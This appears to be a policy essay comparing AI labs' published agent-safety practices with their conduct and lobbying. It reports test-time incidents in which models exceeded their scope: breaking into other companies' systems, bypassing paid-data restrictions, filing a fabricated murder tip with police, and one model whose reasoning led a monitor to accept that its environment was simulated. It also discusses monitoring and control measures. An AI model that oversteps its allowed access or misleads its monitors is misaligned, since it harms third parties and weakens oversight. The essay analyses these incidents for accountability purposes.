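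Some of the findings show weaknesses in the practices themselves. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Shavit and colleagues had feared that an agent and its monitor could fail together, but here the agent's own reasoning caused the monitor to fail, without an attacker.

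Mythos 5 was also involved in the incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs. This time the internet access was deliberate, because the institute then routinely allowed it in its cybersecurity tests. But the institute had no reliable way to keep the agent within the scope of the exercise. Since the institute is a public body, commercial pressure can't explain this mistake.

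#### Agents on other people's websites

The remaining cases did less damage but tested different practices. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on other people's servers, bypassed restrictions on paid data, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the affected sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

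Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing, and the model used a Philadelphia police form to submit an invented account of having seen someone near the scene. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

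Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude's rules for the task. They forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Good default behaviour is meant to cover such gaps, but Claude's judgement did not prevent the false tip. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

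OpenAI had made a similar disclosure two weeks earlier. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the regulator's credentials or changed its data. On the same day, Transluce, an independent research lab, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website.

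Transluce found further misbehaviour on federal and state sites that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. Attributability is meant to remove this uncertainty, but outsiders evidently had no way to recognise these agents that was as reliable as ChatGPT Agent's signature. Criminals won't voluntarily sign their agents, but a lab could sign its own test agents without waiting for a law or an industry standard.

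Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that a Google model had broken into three companies, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Both labs had published rules for limiting agents' powers the year before.

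### Unwilling or unable

A lab that fails to follow its own paper may have been unwilling to pay for the safeguard, or may not have known how to make it work. The difference matters to legislators because penalties and inspections can change the behaviour of a company that is saving money on monitors, but do much less when nobody yet knows how to build a reliable one. In that case, more research or slower development would be a better answer.

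#### Whether the lab knew about the gap

OpenAI's conduct is harder to defend here. Its researchers had written about weak sandboxes in 2023, and its staff had seen agents misusing the shared service weeks before the break-in. If executives also put speed ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring, as the House letter to Altman reported, that is strong evidence of unwillingness.

OpenAI's account points more towards confusion. Its technical report says the significance of the agents' messages "[was] not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response in early July. It adds that some early signals could, with hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. Both explanations could be true, since executives who had turned down better monitoring would also have been less likely to understand what the agents were doing.

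Anthropic didn't know about the open internet connection, but it knew its models could be reckless and had said so when it released some of them. In April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. That effort is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to act, because no public scandal had forced it. But in that effort Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those that other companies ran. It usually checked only a sample of the records from these evaluations, and only after the tests had finished.

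#### How quickly a remedy appeared

If a lab can build a safeguard within weeks of an incident, it could probably have built it before. By 31 August Anthropic had a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also started asking outside testers to check that a sandbox is sealed, state what is off limits and confirm that a challenge is solvable. None of this needed a scientific breakthrough. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have caught the July activity, which suggests that it too could probably have built its safeguard earlier.

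So the lack of monitoring in these tests seems to reflect the labs' priorities more than their ability. They may not have deliberately taken the risk. Both seem to have assumed that a test environment was safe by definition, and so kept their better safeguards for customers. But a company's priorities matter when judging its sincerity, and both labs gave the monitoring of tests too low a priority.

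Inability explains the models' behaviour better than insincerity does. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that Mythos 5 would act as it did. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, even though Anthropic had strong reasons to fix the problem. It could not find a single root cause in the training. In spring 2026, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair, but some flawed ones still got through.

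#### How quickly the lab told people

Quick disclosure is useful evidence of sincerity only if the lab could have kept quiet. OpenAI published within a day of making the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably have identified OpenAI before long. An insincere company in that position would also have disclosed quickly, which makes OpenAI's speed weak evidence.

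Anthropic publicly disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them, and as far as it knew, no victim had noticed them. It could have told only the affected organisations. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of sincerity, although OpenAI's announcement had made it hard to avoid searching for such incidents, and a leak would have been damaging. The false police tip counts against Anthropic, because a police force was left holding an invented statement about a killing for two months. The delay may be due more to slow detection than to reluctance to report, in which case it is evidence of weak monitoring.

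#### What the remedy cost

Both labs slowed some of their work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI said its new controls reduced its "research velocity". On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven the attack, along with models derived from it. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that "neither is stopping". An insincere company would also pause briefly after a scandal, to repair its systems and calm its critics.

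A lasting sacrifice would be more convincing, and OpenAI has promised one. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, at any hour for the most serious alerts. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the people on call needed a reason to stop the agents.

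If most alarms are false, that rule will make researchers lose hours of work and put the staff on call under pressure to dismiss alerts. This has already happened with Anthropic's training environments, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings. If OpenAI published how many alerts it received each quarter, how many led to a pause and how many turned out to be real, outsiders could see whether it was still following the rule.

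OpenAI also plans to extend its reasoning monitors to every task where a model can use tools, and to set thresholds at which misbehaviour in training leads to containment or repair. It will apply alignment tests to models it uses only internally. These plans would close the gap between its products and its research, but most of the evidence about whether they work will be inside the company.

#### An outside check

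METR has examined some of that evidence at Anthropic. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim is correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

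Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and after seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who compared Anthropic's papers only with its published documents would therefore have been too generous. But Anthropic gave a critic access to material that made it look worse, and METR was free to publish its conclusion. An unwilling company would have had good reason to refuse that access, though granting it did not improve the monitoring. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too.

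## Comparing the papers with the labs' political record

A lab can run monitors on its own agents and still oppose a law that would require them. It may think the law is badly drafted, or want to be free to switch the monitors off when they become expensive. Comparing a lab's paper with its products therefore doesn't show whether the lab would accept the same practice as a legal duty. Evidence of that comes from its letters to legislators, public endorsements and political spending.

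### From a recommended practice to a bill

The comparison starts with one practice from a paper, such as automatic monitoring, and a bill that would make it compulsory. The reader then records the lab's position on the bill, when the lab took it and any amendments the lab asked for. The best source is a letter from before the vote, because a company describing its record afterwards can leave out its objections.

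Amendments matter because a lab can praise a bill in public while asking legislators to remove the part that would bind it. But asking for changes can also be honest. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft because this preemption reached too far. The sponsors narrowed it in July, and the group then backed the bill, as Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* recounts. If Public Knowledge had instead raised a new objection after the sponsors fixed the first, a reader might have suspected that it never wanted the law.

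The timing of an endorsement affects how strongly it indicates sincerity. Suppose that 60% of sincere labs and 20% of insincere ones would endorse a strict bill before its first vote, when their support could help it pass. Once the legislature has passed the bill, 80% of sincere labs and 60% of insincere ones would endorse it. Starting from even odds, an early endorsement raises the estimated chance that a lab is sincere to 75%, but a late one raises it only to about 57%. The percentages are invented, but a lab usually gives up less by endorsing a bill when the outcome is nearly settled.

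The hardest step is often finding a bill that covers the same practices as the paper. OpenAI's 2023 white paper mostly describes practices for the agent itself, such as approval gates, identifiers and ways to stop it, and these are largely the responsibility of system deployers. The main American bills of 2026 require the developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, hire auditors and report incidents. A lab could support all of these bills and still have no legal duty to provide a way to stop its agents. Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act is more relevant because it would regulate whose interests an agent serves, so a lab's position on it would be worth recording.

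### OpenAI's requests in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the request in a statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He also endorsed four California bills and proposed that the labs begin work on common standards without waiting for the government.

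The 2023 white paper by Shavit and colleagues described monitoring as something a system deployer or user could set up. Lehane proposed making it a legal requirement for developers, to whom the white paper had assigned the least responsibility. He wrote that developers "should be required to monitor" for models that violate human intent or established boundaries, and to demonstrate that their safeguards work.

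Lehane also wanted companies to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security controls their models bypass without authorisation during development or testing, if the models materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face, and Anthropic would have had to notify the organisations its models broke into.

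The rule would probably not have covered the false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model used a public form and did not bypass any security. The developer would initially decide whether access was "material", and would have to notify only the victim, not the public. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones to include.

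The table sets out the positions in OpenAI's statement and what became of each measure.

| Measure | Subject | OpenAI's position on 9 September 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | Safety duties of frontier developers | States that it has supported all three | Passed before the statement |
| SB 813 (California) | Approval of independent bodies that assess AI risks | Endorsed, though it would prefer a federal system | Enacted |
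| AB 1405 (California) | Registration and independence of AI auditors | Endorsed | Enacted |
| SB 1119 (California) | Children's use of companion chatbots | Endorsed, after recently signalling support | Signed on 10 September |
| AB 1864 (California) | Safety screening by companies that make synthetic genes | Endorsed | Signed on 30 September |
| Federal safety law | Testing, independent assessment and incident reports | Wanted one before Congress adjourned, but named no bill | Congress still at an impasse on 30 September |

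The first row relies on OpenAI's own account. "Supported" could mean a letter before the first committee vote or a friendly comment after the governor signed, and we would need the letters to tell which. The table also leaves out Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the earlier fights over the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. So it can't be used to rank the labs or to show that OpenAI supported regulation before 2026.

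### Why OpenAI changed its mind

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past. He wrote that it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities, but he didn't say which bills he meant or what OpenAI had disliked about them. That makes OpenAI's change of position harder to check than Public Knowledge's.

The explanation is plausible. OpenAI had just found that its agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution". A company that believed this would want more outside checks than before. The explanation fits the bills on auditors and gene synthesis best. Better models have less to do with protecting children who use companion chatbots, but OpenAI had already signalled its support for that bill, so it may not have reconsidered that one.

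Another possible explanation is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed seven weeks earlier. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit over the incident. A company in that position has an obvious reason to be seen asking for rules. But the break-in could also have changed an honest person's view of regulation, so the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was sincere.

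The timing of OpenAI's endorsement is a stronger reason for doubt. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the legislature finished its session on 31 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bills it had passed. OpenAI endorsed the four bills nine days into that period, too late to help them pass the legislature. Newsom signed SB 1119 the next day.

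The endorsements still had some value, because Newsom could have vetoed the bills. Opponents needed a veto, since the bills would have become law even without his signature. The business group CalChamber led the opposition to another AI bill, SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. OpenAI could likewise have opposed the four bills, or kept quiet while others opposed them.

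The bills also differed in how much they required of OpenAI. AB 1864 regulates gene-synthesis companies and makers of synthesis equipment. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes checks on customers and on the genetic material they order, none of which OpenAI would have to perform. SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly regulate the organisations that assess or audit AI. They may lead to more audits of OpenAI later, but as Lehane describes them, they don't require the company to hire an auditor.

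SB 1119 could cost OpenAI much more. It requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and, according to WilmerHale, lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, sue over violations. The other bills WilmerHale surveyed leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. Teenagers use ChatGPT and might be able to sue under this law, so OpenAI's support for it is better evidence of conviction than its support for rules about genes. But OpenAI had already built some of the protections, such as study hours and break reminders, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a competitor without them.

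OpenAI may also want uniform rules because a company saves money by satisfying one auditor instead of several, whatever it thinks about safety. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked for a federal law that overrides state rules. Lehane has since described a plan called "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards until they amount to a national baseline that Congress can write into federal law. He adds that harmonisation shouldn't freeze the requirements, which is reassuring only if Congress is willing to update them.

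There is less reason here to suspect that OpenAI wants to burden smaller rivals. Lehane would apply the frontier rules only to a handful of well-resourced labs and exempt startups. He also opposes using safety rules to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If Congress wrote the law that way, OpenAI and its largest competitors would bear most of its costs.

The most likely explanation is some mixture of these motives. The California endorsements are only weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, since most came late and required it to give up little. Its call for a federal law would be much stronger evidence if the company went on to support a specific bill that binds it, especially one it could still hope to weaken.

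### The federal bills that tested the labs

Congress had such a bill before it when Lehane wrote. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft covered topics from AI literacy to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party.

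Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements, which increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The largest developers would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. One sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

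The July bill overrides state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers. States would keep powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. SB 1119 would therefore probably survive, but state rules on auditing catastrophic risks might not. Even some supporters thought the bill could leave a gap. AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. The Institute for Security and Technology had raised the same concern about OpenAI's blueprint in June.

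Less than a week after the bill's introduction, Representative Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collected praise from policy institutes, safety groups and researchers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". None of the people quoted speaks for a frontier lab, but this is weak evidence about the labs' views, because sponsors choose whom to quote and might prefer not to advertise support from the companies they want to regulate.

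OpenAI's statement is better evidence because OpenAI chose the words itself. By then the FRONTIER Act had been public for nearly seven weeks. Lehane referred to "several serious frontier safety proposals" in Congress and said he expected OpenAI to support legislation that materially raised the safety bar, but he endorsed none by name. The act shares much with OpenAI's blueprint, including independent audits, incident reports and a single national standard, so the company could have endorsed it without abandoning much of what it had asked for.

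OpenAI may have had a good reason to wait. Senators were negotiating a different bill, and a company that commits to one version loses influence over the other. Waiting also let OpenAI take credit for wanting a law without accepting any particular bill's terms. A legislator trying to learn which of these explained the wait could have asked OpenAI to list the changes it would need before endorsing the FRONTIER Act.

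The labs' own proposals differ on a question raised by the Senate negotiations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

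OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI recommend changes to a model but not stop its release, whereas Anthropic's June proposal included a power to block releases. If both labs mean what they proposed, Anthropic should be content with the blocking power in the Senate draft, and OpenAI should either oppose it or explain why it changed its mind. In September Lehane wrote that governments should agree on when development ought to slow or stop, but he didn't say whether a government should be able to stop a company that disagreed. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. A lab could welcome such a bill in general terms while trying to remove the blocking power in negotiations, so the amendments it requests would be better evidence of its position than its press release.

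Progress in the House was also slow. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If they do, a lab that said in 2026 that it wanted a federal law will have another chance to support a bill by name before its first vote.

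### The White House accord

OpenAI wrote that AI-accelerated development demanded "more than voluntary commitments". Twenty days later, on 29 September, its president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. The other signatories were President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

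The accord's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In its four points, the companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give the staff responsible enough power to act. They also promised to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports.

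One clause plainly responds to the summer's incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This covers more than the notification rule Lehane proposed, because it aims to prevent break-ins and includes unintended access of any kind. But Lehane's rule would be a legal duty with a definite trigger, while under this clause a company whose model broke into another firm's systems could still maintain that it had worked to prevent it.

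Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball observes that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump expected the companies to watch one another. Competitors have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they can rarely see inside one another's tests. Hugging Face and the other victims learned of the summer's break-ins by detecting them or because a lab told them, not because a rival had noticed them.

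The audits could add more. An external auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's best monitors did not cover its riskiest tests, or that Anthropic had relied on a single layer of isolation. But the audit reports go to a committee of the company's own directors, who would have to be willing to confront the chief executive if a report was alarming. OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about that arrangement. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, an official outside the company would also receive reports of serious incidents.

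NPR reports that some of the steps also repeat things the companies already did or had promised to do. Those steps committed them to almost nothing new. Even where the steps were new, nobody can tell a sincere lab from an insincere one by its signature, because all the leading labs at the meeting signed, and refusing would have embarrassed the president in front of his guests. Google's and Meta's signatures are therefore very weak evidence of whether either company would support a law with the same contents.

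Signing the accord doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement of 9 September either. Lehane had proposed voluntary standards as an immediate step and said they should complement mandatory safeguards, not replace them. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and Amodei said how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion.

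But members of Congress who don't want to vote on the FRONTIER Act could point to the accord as a reason to wait. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and said on the day of the accord that he would never stifle the technology's growth. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, who has great influence over which bills reach the floor, described agreement on AI legislation as "elusive".

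OpenAI can still show that it wants more than this by publishing its auditor's findings or publicly asking Johnson to schedule a vote on a named bill. Asking for a vote would be more convincing, because it would put the company at odds with a president whose goodwill is valuable to it. The day before the meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. That is evidence that it will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but not that it would let a regulator make the decision.

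### Political money and legal pressure

Brockman and his wife, Anna, also donated a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump, according to Federal Election Commission records cited by The Straits Times. That amount would pay for 250 of the largest research grants OpenAI offered alongside its 2023 white paper.

The Brockmans gave a very large sum to a committee backing a president who opposes the federal law that OpenAI, which Brockman helps lead, now asks for. The money was their own, OpenAI didn't choose the recipient, and they gave it before OpenAI's statement of September 2026. Donors may also support a politician for reasons unrelated to AI, and a defender could add that a donor with access to the president is well placed to argue for safety rules. Legislators will still reasonably give the gift more weight than a white paper, unless they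 see Brockman use his access to argue for a bill.

A fuller comparison would include Leading the Future, a campaign group with donors linked to OpenAI, and the rival group that Anthropic has funded. The candidates these groups support are more informative than their slogans, because a group can advertise concern for safety while spending money to defeat a safety bill's sponsor. Anthropic's spending needs the same scrutiny, because money spent in favour of regulation is also an attempt to shape the rules a company must follow.

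The Lobbying Disclosure Act also requires companies that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. The reports identify the issues and often the bills, but not which side the company took, so a rise in spending could mean a lab is fighting a law or trying to get one passed. To tell which, a reader has to compare each report with letters and testimony from the same months. OpenAI's overview, *Our approach to public policy*, has headings for direct lobbying and political action committees and promises transparency about political engagement, but it gives no amounts.

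The record should also include pressure on a bill's supporters. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, on supporters of SB 53. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Musk, and a company in a lawsuit may legitimately need evidence that outsiders hold. But answering a subpoena takes time and money for lawyers, which a small non-profit can spare much less easily than OpenAI can, and the expense may discourage it from campaigning on the next bill.

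The wording of the demands is the best guide to their purpose, and a reader can compare it with the reasons OpenAI gave in reply to its critics. A dispute with Musk would explain questions about a group's links to him, but questions about the group's conversations with legislators over SB 53 would be much harder to justify that way. OpenAI now counts SB 53 among the laws it has supported, so a journalist could ask it for the letters it sent about the bill in 2025 and the subpoenas it sent that year to people campaigning for the bill.

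## Whether regulators use the research, and whether they should trust it

Labs can influence the rules for agents without getting involved in legislation. Government agencies write much of the detailed guidance, and the officials who draft it can read a governance paper or ask its authors for advice. That is fine if the advice is good, but the influence is hard for outsiders to see because official documents seldom explain where each idea came from.

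### How to trace an idea into an official text

Evidence that a lab influenced an official text can take several forms, from weakest to strongest:

- Timing: the official text appeared after the lab's paper.
- Shared wording: both texts use the same phrases.
- Citation: the official text refers to the paper.
- A regulator's own statement: officials say that they used the lab's advice.
- A provision that would otherwise be absent: a draft lacks it, the lab asks for it, and the next version has it.

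Timing is most useful for ruling out influence. For example, the stop button in the EU's AI Act was already in the European Commission's April 2021 proposal, so it can't have come from OpenAI's 2023 white paper, which gives similar advice on shutting agents down.

Shared wording is good evidence that regulators used a paper only if the wording is unusual. The phrase "human oversight" is common in writing about AI, but a copied mistake would be hard to explain as coincidence. A citation proves that officials knew of a paper, but they may have cited it to support a decision they had already made. Officials can also exaggerate how widely they consulted. The most convincing evidence is a change between drafts that matches a lab's request, but checking for one requires both the drafts and the request, and agencies don't always publish either.

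### Singapore's guide for companies that deploy agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a non-binding guide to AI agents in January 2026. The responsible ministry, MDDI, describes it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has a counterpart to each of the seven practices in OpenAI's white paper, which might suggest that IMDA worked from OpenAI's list. IMDA tells organisations to choose suitable tasks and test the agent, require approval for irreversible actions, and prompt the agent to ask when it is unsure. It also recommends logging the agent's reasoning, monitoring it automatically, giving it its own identity and preparing a fallback in case someone has to terminate it. Both texts use the term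 "action-space" for the range of actions open to an agent.

Yet IMDA doesn't mention OpenAI in its 25 footnotes or its list of further resources. It credits its use of "action-space" to the World Economic Forum, and the term had been standard in machine learning for decades. The only signs that IMDA drew on the white paper are therefore timing and resemblance. The resemblance is weak evidence, because Shavit said that the seven practices should surprise nobody.

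Other labs appear in the footnotes, but mostly as makers of tools. IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's components partly from an Anthropic engineering guide. It also refers readers to Anthropic's and Google's protocols for connecting agents, and to Microsoft's software for testing agents. These references can be worth money, because a company following official guidance may well start with the tools it names. Computer Weekly reported that Google used the launch to talk about its own agent protocols.

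IMDA lists Meta's Rule of Two as a further resource but did not adopt it. IMDA treats access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted systems and the power to change things as separate factors that each increase risk. An agent with all three would be high-risk under IMDA's approach, while under Meta's rule it could not run without supervision.

IMDA also covers matters the white paper mostly leaves out. It wants organisations to audit whether human approvals still work, and to make sure employees don't lose basic skills when agents take over entry-level tasks. It suggests logging an agent's reasoning so that the user can verify the plan, but it should have included the labs' warnings that written reasoning can be misleading.

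The guide holds an organisation accountable for the actions of any agent it deploys. Model developers would welcome that, although a guide for deployers naturally focuses on deployers' duties. IMDA advises buyers to reconsider a deployment if the supplier's contract leaves gaps in security or performance guarantees. A small firm could follow this advice only by finding another supplier or doing without the agent.

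IMDA says it worked with "leading companies" to collect best practices, but the January version doesn't name them. The May 2026 revision drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies involving Google, Tencent, PwC and Workday, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The Google case study presumably required Google's cooperation, but it illustrates the guidance rather than setting a new requirement.

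Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* notes that the revision also adds a discussion of risks from many agents working together and more detailed technical controls. A lab or any of the other companies may have asked for these. The only contributor who is easy to identify is a lawyer, Rajesh Sreenivasan, the head of technology at Rajah & Tann. The firm's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* says that he supplied some of the additions. A law firm has an incentive to advertise this, but it is still more than IMDA's January version discloses about any company.

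### A report that treats lab documents as evidence

The companion report on agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus relies on the labs much more openly. Its lead writers, Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, describe research publications, documentation and risk frameworks from leading labs as "the empirical basis" for identifying their ten principles. The report cites at least nine documents from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one that the two companies wrote together.

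The report has no legal force, but it could easily reach regulators. Singapore organised the conference behind it, and its contributors include staff of IMDA, AISI and the EU's AI Office. The table shows how the report uses some of the labs' documents.

| Lab document | What the companion report takes from it | What it adds or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's white paper (2023) | Ruling out some actions, a ledger for users, reliable shutdown | Adds milder responses than shutdown, and ways to reverse actions |
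| Google's security paper (2025) | Permissions that change with the task, detailed logs | Adds tamper-proof records, from IBM research |
| Microsoft's catalogue of failures (2025) | Agent identity as a defence against impersonation, controls on memory | Adds clearing an agent's memory after each session, a Tencent practice |
| Anthropic's study of agent autonomy (2026) | Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more | Leaves out other explanations for the pattern |

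One of the additions improves on OpenAI's division of responsibility. In the white paper, the "system deployer" both builds and runs the product. Casper and Mindermann separate the agent's developer from its deployer, and give cloud platforms their own duties. In the expenses example, the software vendor would be the agent's developer and the employer would be the deployer, which fits the employer better than any role in the white paper.

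Casper and Mindermann treat Anthropic's study less carefully. They conclude from it that human oversight changes form with experience but doesn't disappear. That is Anthropic's interpretation, and the same data fit other explanations. An official who reads only the companion report gets Anthropic's interpretation along with its numbers.

The report also treats agreement between companies as a sign that a practice is sound, on the grounds that they arrived at it independently. Suppose 80% of labs would recommend a practice that works, and 40% would recommend one that doesn't. Starting from even odds that a practice works, five independent recommendations raise the odds to 32 to 1 (2⁵). If one lab decides to recommend it and the other four copy that lab, the odds rise only to 2 to 1.

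The labs are unlikely to be fully independent of one another. They read one another's papers and belong to the same industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Chris Meserole of the Forum sat on the Consensus's steering committee. Casper and Mindermann also find that governments' frameworks agree with industry practice. But IMDA wrote one of those frameworks with help from companies, so part of that agreement may reflect the companies' own input.

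Some contributors also co-wrote research that the report cites, including Gabriel Nicholas of Anthropic and Tori Westerhoff of Microsoft. They took part as individuals and probably know that research better than anyone. But the contributor list doesn't show who suggested which passage, so when the report cites a lab's paper, readers can't tell whether an independent researcher or one of the paper's own authors suggested it.

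Documentation is also limited evidence of what a company does. Casper and Mindermann cite OpenAI's statement that its Codex agents work in isolated environments with network access off by default. The report came out in the same month that other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The statement about Codex may be accurate, but it describes one product, not how the company runs its agents in general.

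### The American inquiry into agent security

CAISI's process is the easiest to trace, because outsiders can read the questions and many of the answers. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) opened the inquiry on 8 January. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic dated their replies 9 March. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues at CAISI published their *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026) on 18 May.

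In its reply, Anthropic (2026) called the inquiry timely and its questions urgent. According to Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic warned CAISI that people stop examining approval requests when they see too many. Microsoft argued that humans should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions. OpenAI pointed out that harm can come from an unlucky sequence of tool calls even if no password or login fails. Google proposed running agents that handle sensitive data on hardware that keeps the data encrypted during processing.

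These are serious points, and independent evidence supports some of them. But several submissions also recommend the sender's own products. Microsoft gave the approval feature in its Copilot Studio as an example, and Amazon's cloud business gave its own system for managing access. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) links to security products from OpenAI and Anthropic in its footnotes. Companies naturally describe the tools they know, but CAISI's staff still have to separate the general requirement from the product. Otherwise, a standard could describe what one supplier sells.

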